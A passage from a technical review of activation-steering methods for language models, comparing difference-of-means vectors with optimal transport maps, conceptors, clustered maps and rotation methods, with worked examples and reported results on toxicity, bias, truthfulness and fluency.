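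Gao and colleagues call the hypothesis a conceptual framework because nobody can observe the underlying concept directions. They conclude that uneven steering comes from geometry rather than imperfect vectors. But the results on Llama suggest that imperfect vectors account for part of the unevenness, because cleaning the vector made it possible to steer many concepts that had hardly responded before.

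## Matching spread as well as mean with transport maps

Adding a difference of means shifts a set of hidden states without changing its spread. If the states are more or less spread out under the target condition, some of the shifted states land where the model's own states rarely lie. Transport maps adjust the spread as well as the mean.

### The cheapest way to turn one distribution into another

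There are many ways to move a pile of earth into a hole of the same volume, and optimal transport is the problem of finding the one that takes the least total work. In steering, the pile is the distribution of hidden states under the source condition, and the hole is their distribution under the target condition. The work of moving a state is usually measured as the squared distance it travels.

For most distributions, no simple formula gives the best map. One does exist for Gaussian distributions, bell-shaped clouds that a mean **μ** and a covariance matrix **Σ** describe completely. The covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate and the extent to which each pair of coordinates varies together. With s for source and t for target, the map is

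T(**x**) = **μ**ₜ + **A**(**x** − **μ**ₛ), where **A** = **R**⁻¹(**RΣ**ₜ**R**)^½**R**⁻¹

and **R** is the square root of **Σ**ₛ, the matrix whose square is **Σ**ₛ.

If the two covariances are equal, **Σ**ₜ is **R**², so the middle factor is the square root of **R**⁴, which is **R**². Then **A** is the identity, and the map becomes **x** + (**μ**ₜ − **μ**ₛ). Adding the difference of means is therefore the optimal transport map between two Gaussians with the same covariance.

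In one dimension, **A** is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the transport map is 4 + 2x. It sends 2 to 8 and −2 to 0, whereas translation sends them to 6 and 2. Both maps move the mean to 4, but a point two standard deviations above the source mean ends up two above the target mean under the transport map and only one above it under translation.

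The map 4 − 2x also produces the target distribution, but it sends 2 to 0 and −2 to 8. It moves points an average squared distance of 25, compared with 17 for 4 + 2x, so the map with the smallest average squared distance is the one that keeps the points in order.

Unlike shape replacement and Procrustes rotation, this calculation needs only means and covariances, not matched points. But it misses any change that leaves the means and covariances unchanged. If a new instruction made the points of a cloud trade places, the transport map wouldn't move any of them, while the linear deltas would capture each point's move.

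### One neuron at a time

A full map between clouds in thousands of dimensions is hard to estimate. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, therefore treat each neuron (each coordinate of a layer's output) separately. Their method, Linear-AcT, first averages the activations over the tokens of each text. For each neuron, it then sorts the source and target values separately, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line through the pairs by least squares. If the source values are −1, 0 and 1 and the target values are 2, 4 and 6, the line is again 4 + 2x. Fixing the slope at 1 gives a simpler method, Mean-AcT, which adds the difference of means at every layer.

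An intervention at one layer changes what the next layer receives, so Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, each on activations already changed by the earlier maps. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves toward its transported position. In the example, λ = ½ moves 2 to 5, halfway to 8. When the aim is to suppress a behavior, the method does not change values outside the range of the fitting data, where the line is least reliable.

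In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Rodríguez and colleagues found that neuron activations had different standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences, a difference the slope can correct. Correcting it doesn't guarantee better text. In the comparison above, Linear-AcT beat the plain difference of means on some benchmarks and lost to it on others.

Fitting each neuron alone also ignores correlations. Suppose two neurons have mean 0 and variance 1 under both conditions, but are uncorrelated under the source condition and have a correlation of 0.8 under the target condition. Linear-AcT changes nothing, because each neuron's distribution already matches the target. The full Gaussian map is a matrix with rows (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). It sends (1, 1) to (1.34, 1.34) and (1, −1) to (0.45, −0.45), so it stretches the cloud of activations along the direction where the two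 neurons have equal values and shrinks it along the direction where they have opposite values.

### The affine map that changes the states least

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the affine map that achieves a given goal while moving the hidden states as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. They apply their maps only to states that carry the source concept, such as toxicity.

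If the only goal is to give both groups the same mean, it is enough to translate one group by the difference of means. After this shift, no linear classifier can tell the groups apart better than chance. A nonlinear classifier might still separate them, because the groups can differ in spread.

If the covariances have to match too, the Gaussian transport map is the solution. The proof requires full-rank covariances, meaning some variance in every direction. It doesn't require the states to be Gaussian, but if they aren't, the map may leave differences other than those in mean and covariance. Singh and colleagues also prove that the map removes one kind of clustering, by making the expected squared distance between two states the same whether they come from the same group or from different groups.

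In one test, a classifier predicted people's professions from Llama-2-7B's hidden states for their biographies. The average gap between men and women in correct identifications was 0.143 without steering, 0.139 after a translation that matched the means, and 0.085 after matching the covariances as well. Accuracy barely changed. In a similar test with two dialects of English, the two maps reduced bias about equally.

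Singh and colleagues used GPT-2 Large for text generation. Translation lowered the share of toxic completions from 25 to 16 percent, and the full map lowered it to 9 percent. However, perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with translation and to 30.7 with the full map. Because the full map reduced toxicity more but also raised perplexity more, we can't tell from these results whether a stronger translation would have done as well.

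### Replacing one concept with another

Singh's maps need a rule to decide which states to move. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a single affine map that replaces one concept with another and can be applied to every state.

A common way to erase a concept is to remove a state's component along the steering vector. Subtracting that component twice reverses it, which is supposed to turn the concept into its opposite. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that each operation achieves its goal with the least change to the states if the states have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Real hidden states don't meet these conditions, so the general solutions correct for the covariance.

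A reflection also works in both directions. If it turns horses into motorcycles, it turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer replaces this symmetry with a one-way requirement: after the map, the states must covary with the source label exactly as they covaried with the target label before. Let **u** be the covariance of the states with the source label and **v** their covariance with the target label. Each points from the overall mean toward the mean of its concept. For a single pair of concepts, the solution moves a state **x** by

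(**v** − **u**) × **u**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**) / (**u**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**u**),

where **μ** and **Σ** are the mean and covariance of general text. All states move along the same line, and the factor after the multiplication sign measures how much of the source concept a state contains. A motorcycle state stays put if it contains nothing of the horse direction by this measure. MidSteer thus uses covariance to decide how far each state should move, and makes no attempt to reproduce the target's spread.

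On Llama-2-7B-chat, Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer to replace toxicity with helpfulness. At the highest strength, the toxicity score fell from 0.371 to 0.281, while the scores for helpfulness and unrelated concepts held steady. The reflection method left toxicity at 0.380 at the same strength, and its score for unrelated concepts fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, however, toxicity at strength 3 was 0.279 with MidSteer and 0.253 with the reflection, against 0.265 without steering. Neither method reduced helpfulness. The other baseline was a covariance-corrected reflection, so the experiment doesn't show how MidSteer compares with adding a difference of means.

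### Estimating a covariance from few examples

In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) use the full Gaussian map to change a model's answer to a factual prompt. They generate about 100 paraphrases of a prompt such as "The US president is" and record the last-layer hidden state at the final token. They record the states again with an added instruction that makes the model give the new answer. The map takes the first set of states to the second, and they apply it only to new prompts that lie close enough to the paraphrases.

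On new paraphrases, Llama-2-7B gave the new answer 82 percent of the time with this map and 41 percent with the difference of means. For GPT2-XL, the figures were 85 and 35 percent. The gap was smaller on the original prompts, where Llama scored 98 and 91 percent. On one set of questions that combine the new fact with another, such as the name of the president's son, the map raised Llama's score from 21 to 44 percent but GPT2-XL's only from 48 to 50. The difference-of-means baseline always added the difference once, so a larger multiple might have narrowed these gaps.

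The results are surprisingly good given how little data is used to estimate the covariance. Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A hundred states span at most 99 directions around their mean, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,997 others. The transport formula divides by the source spread, so it is undefined in those directions.

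The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a small constant to the variance in every direction. Scialanga and colleagues set it to 0.01 for GPT2-XL and 0.5 for Llama. In directions that neither cloud covers, both estimated variances equal the constant, so their ratio is 1 and the map only translates. With so few examples, a full-covariance map therefore reshapes the cloud in at most a few hundred directions, and in those it also fits sampling noise.

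Estimates of variance improve slowly with more data. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, and there were ten times as many independent Gaussian states as dimensions, the estimated variances along the principal axes would still range from about 0.47 to 1.73. A transport map between two such samples would stretch some directions and shrink others, even though both samples came from the same distribution.

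MidSteer avoids much of this work because it estimates one covariance from general text and reuses it for every concept. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 prompts, which took less than 30 minutes for Qwen2.5-14B, and found that using more than 5,000 prompts changed results on Llama-2-7B little. Singh's and Scialanga's maps need a separate covariance for each condition. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues first compressed Llama's states to 768 dimensions. Linear-AcT needs only a slope and an intercept per neuron.

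### Conceptors as soft projections

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, build a steering matrix from the target states alone. They stack *n* recorded states as the rows of a matrix **X** and compute **R** = **X**ᵀ**X**/*n*, the average product of each state with itself (this **R** is not the square root used earlier). They don't subtract the mean first, so **R** reflects both where the cloud is and how it spreads. The conceptor is

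**C** = **R**(**R** + α⁻²**I**)⁻¹,

where **I** is the identity and α, the aperture, controls how much passes through. The steered state is β**Ch**, with β as an overall scale.

A conceptor scales each principal direction of **R** by a factor between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary projection either keeps a direction in full or deletes it. If the target states have mean square λ along a principal direction, **C** multiplies that component by λ/(λ + α⁻²). Postmus and Abreu found that α = 0.1 usually worked best, so α⁻² = 100. A direction with λ = 900 then keeps 90 percent of its component, one with λ = 100 keeps half, and one with λ = 1 keeps about 1 percent. The α⁻² term also keeps **R** + α⁻²**I** invertible when there are few examples.

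A conceptor shrinks a state toward the origin in the directions where the target states have small components. It uses no source distribution and isn't designed to give the steered states the target's mean or covariance, so it isn't a transport map.

On GPT-J, conceptors did better than additive steering on simple word tasks. Accuracy with a conceptor was 82 percent for naming a country's capital and 59 percent for translating English words into French, compared with 64 and 34 percent with a mean-centred vector. Two conceptors can also be combined with a logical AND, which roughly keeps the directions that both allow. On three two-part tasks, this worked better than averaging two steering vectors. Postmus and Abreu chose the best layer and settings for each method and did not measure the effect on the model's other abilities. A conceptor for 4,096 dimensions takes up 67 megabytes, and they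 note that it needs more examples than a vector does.

### Clusters instead of covariances

Another way to avoid a large covariance is to divide each cloud into clusters. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS), because a concept such as toxicity takes several forms, including insults and threats, which may lie in different regions of the space. If paired clusters have the same shape, the transport map between them is a translation, so CHaRS needs only their centroids.

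CHaRS first solves a small transport problem between the toxic and non-toxic clusters. The resulting plan specifies how much of each toxic cluster goes to each non-toxic one. CHaRS then computes a displacement for each toxic cluster, from its centroid to the weighted average of the non-toxic centroids it goes to. It moves a new hidden state by a mixture of these displacements, with more weight on those of nearby clusters.

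Makarov (2026) proves in *One Vector or Many?* that the cluster displacements, weighted by cluster size, average to the difference of means for any transport plan. For example, suppose 75 percent of the toxic states lie at 0 and 25 percent at 4, while 75 percent of the non-toxic states lie at 6 and 25 percent at 14. The means are 1 and 8, so the difference is 7. A sharp plan sends 0 to 6 and 4 to 14, giving displacements of 6 and 10. A blurred plan sends both clusters to the overall non-toxic mean of 8, giving displacements of 8 and 4. Both pairs have a weighted average of 7.

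A clustered map can therefore differ from adding the difference of means only for states whose mixing weights differ from the cluster sizes. Makarov measured how much they differ in Gemma-2-2B and in Granite-3.1-2B, a small open model from IBM, with maps fitted to 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments.

With the default settings of the CHaRS code, the average push (the vector that the map adds to a state at strength 1) differed from the difference of means by only 0.7 to 2.7 percent of the latter's length. These settings use four clusters of averages over whole texts, which lie close together and far from any single token's state. Each token is about equally far from all four clusters, so the map weights them roughly by size. At strength 2, the clustered map and the plain vector produced identical text for about half of the prompts.

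Makarov also ran the original code at every layer and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT. The two methods were equivalent in all eight tests, within margins of 10 percent for toxicity and 2 percent for perplexity. Abdullaev and colleagues had reported that CHaRS produced 21 percent less toxicity than Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B. Makarov saw no such advantage, but used less fitting data and always took the model's most likely next token, whereas Abdullaev and colleagues sampled. Makarov did not test jailbreaking, where the CHaRS results are most extensive.

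A second version, which Makarov calls the selective map, departs further from the difference of means. It sorts individual tokens into 32 clusters, uses a sharp plan and gives much more weight to the nearest clusters. Its average push differed from the difference of means by 17 to 22 percent on the test prompts, compared with 5 to 13 percent on the tokens used to fit it. The component along the difference of means still had 85 to 93 percent of the full length. Individual tokens varied more, with typical sideways components 0.3 to 0.4 times as long as the difference of means.

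### Equal strength and matched toxicity

The selective map reduced toxicity more than the plain difference of means did. Makarov steered one middle layer of each model as it continued 3,000 prompts that often lead to toxic text. At strength 3, the difference of means cut the average toxicity score from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite. The selective map's scores were 39 percent lower than that on Gemma and 61 percent lower on Granite.

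Comparing methods at the same nominal strength favors whichever one pushes harder. On Granite, the selective map's median perplexity was also 17 percent higher than the plain vector's, so at equal strength its output was less toxic but less fluent. To compare the methods at equal toxicity, Makarov ran the plain vector at strengths up to 6 and traced how its perplexity rose as toxicity fell. The plain vector needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match the selective map's toxicity, and at those strengths it was less fluent than the selective map.

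The table gives each clustered map's difference from the plain vector at strength 3. Negative numbers favor the clustered map.

| Clustered map | Toxicity at equal strength, Gemma | Toxicity at equal strength, Granite | Perplexity at matched toxicity, Gemma | Perplexity at matched toxicity, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +2% | +1% | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| Selective map | −39% | −61% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
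| Nearly constant map | −30% | −29% | −2.0% | −7.5% |

The differences for the CHaRS defaults are not statistically significant. The last row is a control that uses the same clusters and plan as the selective map but gives almost every token the same push. It lowered toxicity partly by pushing 4 to 10 percent harder along the difference of means, and at matched toxicity its gain in fluency was significant only on Granite. Since one nearly constant vector achieved much of the reduction, the experiment doesn't establish that the benefit comes from treating tokens differently. Makarov also didn't try simpler pairings, such as sending each toxic cluster to the nearest non-toxic one, so the benefit may not depend on optimal transport.

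Matching toxicity also requires checking that the text is still intact. When Makarov gave the selective map a blurred plan, the output at strength 3 collapsed into repeated fragments. On Gemma, the share of distinct four-word sequences was 0.53, compared with about 0.9 for the plain vector. Broken text tends to score as less toxic, and perplexity can fail to reflect the damage because a loop of short words is easy to predict. Median perplexity on Gemma fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3 as the text got worse. With a sharp plan, the selective map produced about as much repetition as the plain vector.

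The choice of toxicity classifier also matters, because the main one was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps. The selective map's advantage on Granite held under two other classifiers. On Gemma, it held under only one of them, at strength 3, where that classifier measured a 9 percent reduction instead of 39. When a commercial judge model determined which outputs counted as equally toxic, the fluency gain at strength 3 shrank to 4.8 percent on Gemma and 6.4 percent on Granite.

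## Rotating instead of adding, with angle and length tested separately

A hidden state has a direction and a length, and adding a steering vector usually changes both. Suppose a state is 10 units long and at right angles to a concept direction, such as the difference of means for positive sentiment. Adding 10 units along that direction turns the state by 45 degrees. Its alignment with the concept (the cosine of the angle between them) rises from 0 to 0.71, and its length rises to 14.1. If the state is 20 units long, the same addition gives an alignment of only 0.45 and a length of 22.4. The strength α alone therefore does not determine how far a state turns or how much it grows.

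You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, derive the new length for a state **x** and a unit concept direction **s**:

‖**x** + α**s**‖² = ‖**x**‖² + 2α**s**ᵀ**x** + α².

The middle term is negative when the state points away from the concept, so an addition can also shorten a state. Adding 5 units to a state of length 10 with alignment −0.5 shortens it to 8.7, and adding another 5 brings it back to 10.

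Rotation methods turn the hidden state toward the concept and keep its length fixed. They are based on the assumption that the state's direction encodes the concept and that changing its length only does harm.

### What normalization layers do with length

The main argument for rotation is that most current models normalize a hidden state before it enters an attention block or a multilayer perceptron. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, so a state and a copy twice as long produce the same output. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out that RMSNorm followed by attention is equivalent to projecting each state onto a sphere of radius 1 and then applying attention with different weights. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) likewise describes a block's computation as depending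 far more on a state's direction than on its length.

However, the length still matters later. The model adds a block's output to the original state, not to the normalized copy:

new state = **x** + F(Norm(**x**)),

where F is the block. Two states with the same direction receive the same output, but it turns the longer one less. If the output is 5 units long and at right angles to the state, it turns a state of length 10 by 27 degrees and a state of length 20 by 14 degrees.

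For the same reason, *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that a late layer can overwrite a state only if its output is about as long as the state itself. Lengthening a state by steering therefore makes it harder for every later layer to change it, whether the change would be useful or harmful. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' outputs become much smaller relative to the state near the middle of the model and stay small until the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes a redesigned network to remove this imbalance.

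### Turning a state toward a concept

To derive the rotation, write the state as **x** = r**u**, where r is its length and **u** its direction. Its alignment with the concept is c = **s**ᵀ**u**. Subtracting the concept part from **u** and rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives

**v** = (**u** − c**s**)/√(1 − c²),

which contains everything in the state's direction apart from the concept. The state is then

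**x** = r(c**s** + √(1 − c²)**v**).

Since **s** and **v** are perpendicular, turning the state within their plane only changes how much of each it contains. There are two simple ways to decide how far to turn. A fixed-target rotation gives every state the same final alignment γ:

**y** = r(γ**s** + √(1 − γ²)**v**).

A fixed-angle rotation turns every state by the same number of degrees, stopping at the concept direction if it would overshoot. For example, if three states start at 60, 90 and 120 degrees from the concept direction, a fixed turn of 45 degrees leaves them at 15, 45 and 75 degrees, with alignments of 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26. Rotating to a target alignment of 0.71 instead leaves all three at 45 degrees.

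You et al. use a third rule, which rotates the state by a fraction t of its remaining angle. A gate sets t for each token. The gate leaves the state unchanged unless the state leans toward the unwanted side of the concept by more than a threshold. Beyond that threshold, t increases as the state leans further.

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, had earlier reached the same kind of plane through a reflection. They train a linear classifier to separate wanted from unwanted states, with a boundary that passes through the origin. If **w** is the vector perpendicular to this boundary, the mirror image of a state is

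**x** − 2(**w**ᵀ**x**)**w**/‖**w**‖².

The mirror image differs from the state only by a multiple of **w**, so the state, its mirror image and **w** all lie in one plane. A small neural network predicts how far to turn the state within that plane. The method edits only states that the classifier puts on the unwanted side.

In contrast, *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates every hidden state in the same fixed plane. The plane's first axis is a difference of means, and its second is the main direction in which that difference varies from layer to layer. Only the part of the state inside the plane changes. Vu and Nguyen prefer this plane to the one spanned by the state and the concept direction, which may contain other strong features of the state.

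Rotating within a fixed plane also limits how closely a state can align with the concept. If a state has length 10 but its component in the plane has length 3, no rotation in that plane can raise its cosine similarity with the concept direction above 0.3.

Vu and Nguyen also show that older methods are equivalent to rotations once normalization removes the state's length. Adding a vector turns the state toward the concept direction by less than 180 degrees, and deleting the concept component leaves the state at exactly 90 degrees to that direction.

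### Turning each state does not rotate the whole cloud

These methods preserve the length of every state, but most do not preserve the distances between states. Suppose the concept direction is (1, 0, 0) and two states are at (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), which are 14.1 apart. Rotating both to an alignment of 0.7 with the concept direction moves them to (7, 7.1, 0) and (7, 0, 7.1). Each is still 10 units long, but they are now 10.1 apart, and at an alignment of 1 they would coincide.

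A rigid rotation multiplies every state by the same matrix Q, so it would keep them 14.1 apart. Procrustes rotation applies one such matrix to a whole cloud of states. Angular Steering turns every state in the same plane, so it is also rigid if it turns them all by the same angle. If it instead turns them to the same final angle, states that differed only in their angle within the plane become identical.

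Addition can reach the same alignment without bringing the two states closer together. Adding 9.8 units along the concept moves them to (9.8, 10, 0) and (9.8, 0, 10), where their alignment is also 0.7 and they are still 14.1 apart. In this example, addition shifts the centroid and leaves the centered shape intact, while turning each state shrinks the shape to 71 percent of its size. A rigid rotation would preserve the shape, so results from turning states toward a concept are not evidence about rotating the whole cloud rigidly.

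### Early evidence for keeping the length

Pham and Nguyen found that hidden states at the same layer had similar lengths in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They argued that an additive method must either change these lengths or steer too weakly to be useful.

Their first test used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, taking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice. Llama-2 scored 29.6 percent without steering and 51.8 percent with their method. Inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, scored 33.7 percent at its recommended strength. Perplexity on ordinary text was 13.7 both without steering and with their method. With ITI, it was 14.2 at the recommended strength and 134 at a little over three times that strength.

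Keeping the length was not enough to produce this gain. When Pham and Nguyen removed the network that predicts the angle and used the reflection alone, the length stayed the same but the score fell to 30.1 percent. The comparison with ITI also involves several differences at once, because their method has a trained angle predictor and a classifier that decides which states to edit. On Mistral, the full method raised the score only from 54.3 to 55.0 percent.

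The rotation method of You et al. needs no training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the average of three TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores from 38.2 to 53.2, compared with 40.5 for plain addition. It also raised the score for open-ended answers from 48.2 to 54.6, compared with 49.7 for addition. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rotation raised the open-ended score from 74.4 to 77.8, while addition lowered it to 68.0.

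Rotation can ruin the output even though it preserves the length of every hidden state. When You and colleagues raised the maximum rotation in steps in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 27 to 46 percent, but the share of informative open-ended answers fell from 96 to 12 percent. The open-ended score, which counts both truth and informativeness, was 36.2 without steering, peaked at 54.3 at half strength, and fell to 11.4 at full strength.

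Each method had its own tuned strength in these experiments, so the methods could differ in how far they turned the hidden states as well as in how they affected the states' lengths.

### Six methods at matched alignment

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the effects of changing a hidden state's angle and length by comparing six methods that all use the same concept direction.

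| Method | New state | Keeps the length? | Same alignment for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | **x** + α**s** | No | No |
| Addition with length restored | r(**x** + α**s**)/‖**x** + α**s**‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | **x** + α**s**, with α chosen for each token | No | Yes |
| Fixed-target rotation | r(γ**s** + √(1 − γ²)**v**) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | r(cos θ′ **s** + sin θ′ **v**), where θ′ is the angle left after the turn | Yes | No |
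| Fixed-target rotation with length scaling | βr(γ**s** + √(1 − γ²)**v**) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

Matched addition leaves the part of the state perpendicular to the concept alone. This part has length r√(1 − c²), so reaching alignment γ requires

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

The new length is r√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²). A state that starts at right angles to the concept becomes 5 percent longer at a target γ of 0.3, 15 percent at 0.5 and 40 percent at 0.7. The state's final direction is the same as under fixed-target rotation, so any difference between the two methods must come from length.

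Some methods in the table use one setting for every token, so they cannot give all tokens the same alignment. For these methods, Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the strength or angle at which the average alignment equaled the target. Individual tokens could still end up well above or below the target.

A theoretical result also favors adjusting the strength to the input. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed addition in a simplified model that converts the steered state directly into next-token probabilities. As the strength grows, the probability of most tokens first rises and then falls. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak at higher strengths than the others, and the strength at which each token peaks depends on the context. The paper's experiments on 11 language models support these predictions. The simplified model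 has no normalization layer, so different lengths are not the only reason one α does not suit every input.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They computed each concept direction from 256 pairs of positive and negative examples, and steered every token at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB movie reviews for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. To check whether steering damaged the models, they measured perplexity on 200 passages from Wikipedia and accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

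### Direction carries the concept

Before steering, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers, or probes, to recognize each concept from one of three inputs: the raw state, the state rescaled to length 1, or the length alone. On SST-2, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 percent accurate, respectively, where chance is 50. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Probes given only the length scored between 45 and 58 percent.

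This is better evidence than the earlier finding by You and colleagues that true and false answers have nearly the same average length, because an average can hide differences that a classifier could use, and these probes found almost none. The test is weak for truthfulness in Gemma, where even the raw states gave only 57.6 percent. It also covers only four datasets and three concepts, so it doesn't rule out that length carries other information, such as the model's certainty.

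Hidden-state lengths varied more than Pham and Nguyen's results on three models would imply. At the steered layer, the standard deviation for the last prompt token was 6 to 9 percent of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53 percent in Gemma. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma's additional normalization layers after each block. When they pooled all prompt tokens, the figure was at least 100 percent in almost every model and reached 479 percent in one, partly because the first token's state is unusually long in Llama and Qwen. Hidden states therefore do not all lie on one sphere, but rotation doesn't require them to, because it preserves each state's own length.

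### The same direction with different lengths

At low target alignments, matched addition and fixed-target rotation performed similarly. At high target alignments, rotation caused much higher perplexity and a larger loss of MMLU accuracy, although the two methods affected the target behavior similarly on average. Fixed-target rotation had the highest task scores of the five main methods at a target of 0.5, so it changed the behavior effectively, but it damaged the text.

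Aparin and Gaintseva then varied only the length, by rotating each state to a fixed alignment and multiplying its length by β, which ranged from 0.9 to 1.2. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered value and the change in task score in percentage points, averaged over models and datasets.

| Target alignment | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
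|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, making the states 20 percent longer gave the lowest perplexity in every fold, where a fold is one split of the data for a given model and dataset. Aparin and Gaintseva count 70 folds, although seven models, four datasets and two folds would make 56. They tried no increase above 20 percent, so the best length may be greater. At this target, matched addition would lengthen a state by 40 percent if the state started at right angles to the concept.

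But even the best result at 0.7 has a perplexity 83.5 times the unsteered value, so the model's predictions have broken down. The task score is also lower there than at 0.5. At 0.3, where steering already brings most of the gain, changing β from 1.0 to 1.2 lowers perplexity by only about 1 percent. Length therefore has its largest effect at strengths too high to be useful. The 70B model also raises the averages considerably, since its perplexity ratio at 0.7 was 453 with the original length and 282 with the longer states.

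Keeping the length did not reliably help or hurt when one setting applied to all tokens. Plain addition and addition with the length restored gave similar task scores and perplexities. Fixed-angle rotation also preserves length, but its perplexity was much higher at large targets. One difference between rotation and addition is how they treat states that start at different angles. For states of length 10 that start 60, 90 and 120 degrees from the concept direction, adding 10 units gives alignments of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.50. Turning each state by 45 degrees gives a wider range, from 0.97 to 0.26, so the state that starts at 60 degrees ends up almost fully aligned with the concept.

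The first token's hidden state is unusually long, which may also matter. Adding a fixed vector barely turns it, whereas rotating by a fixed angle turns it as far as any other token's. Later tokens often attend heavily to the first one, so changing it could affect the whole text. Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this.

Alignment and length do not fully determine a state, because the remaining part, **v**, can point in many directions. Aparin and Gaintseva also tested turning **v** by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, while keeping alignment and length fixed. This raised perplexity by 22 to 23 percent and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Turning **v** half as far raised perplexity by 5 to 6 percent and lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.3 points. Keeping the original **v**, as all six methods do, was therefore better than the alternatives they tried.

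Other choices of **v** might do better. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes choosing, from all states with the required alignment, the one that disturbs other features least, instead of taking the shortest turn. Aparin and Gaintseva tried random directions, main directions of variation and directions from other datasets, but chose none of them to reduce damage.

### Does a longer state have more capacity?

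Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the length of a state determines how much information it can represent. When a rotation makes the concept a large part of a state without changing the state's length, less room remains for everything else. For a state that starts at right angles to the concept, a target of 0.7 shrinks the remaining part to 71 percent of its original length. Making the whole state 20 percent longer raises that part to 86 percent. This would explain why extra length helps only at high targets.

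However, in a model that normalizes each block's input, the extra length cannot give the next block more information, because states for different values of β have the same direction and become identical after normalization. A probe trained on normalized states would also give the same result for all of them. The benefit has to arise later, when blocks add their outputs to states of different lengths.

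A simpler explanation is that the later blocks' outputs turn a longer state less. Strong steering gives these blocks inputs unlike those they normally receive, so some of their outputs may be harmful. Those outputs would do less damage to the information already in a longer state. Measuring how far the later blocks turn states of different lengths would test this explanation, but Aparin and Gaintseva report no such measurement.

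The comparison between plain addition and addition with the length restored is a problem for both explanations. At an average alignment of 0.7, plain addition should make many states much longer. If length protects the text, shrinking those states back should raise perplexity, yet the two methods gave similar results. The benefit of length therefore seems to depend on which tokens the intervention turns and how far, which neither explanation covers.

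## What a changed instruction does to hidden states

Cheng and Kriegeskorte change the instruction in a prompt, record how the hidden states move, and look for the simplest map that reproduces the movement. In the work covered so far, researchers instead chose a kind of map first and then measured how well it steered. If a translation reproduces all of the movement, a steering vector could in principle replace the instruction, but no single vector can reproduce a movement that includes a rotation or a shear.

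Earlier work showed that prompts rearrange hidden states. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), for example, groups the hidden states of sentences by class and measures how separable the groups are. This shows that the arrangement has changed, but many different maps could produce the same change in separability.

### Models, inputs and pairs of instructions

Three of the six models process only text: OPT-2.7B (an older Meta model with no instruction training), Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The other three also accept images. BLIP-2 connects an image encoder to OPT-2.7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B connects one to a Qwen2 model, and Qwen3-VL-8B's main training included mixed text and images. The models have 28 to 36 layers.

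Each dataset has two attributes, and the instruction determines which one the model should report.

| Dataset | Inputs | First attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionalStory | 1,920 short stories | 8 topics | 8 emotions |
| WritingStyle | 1,440 passages | 4 topics | 6 styles |
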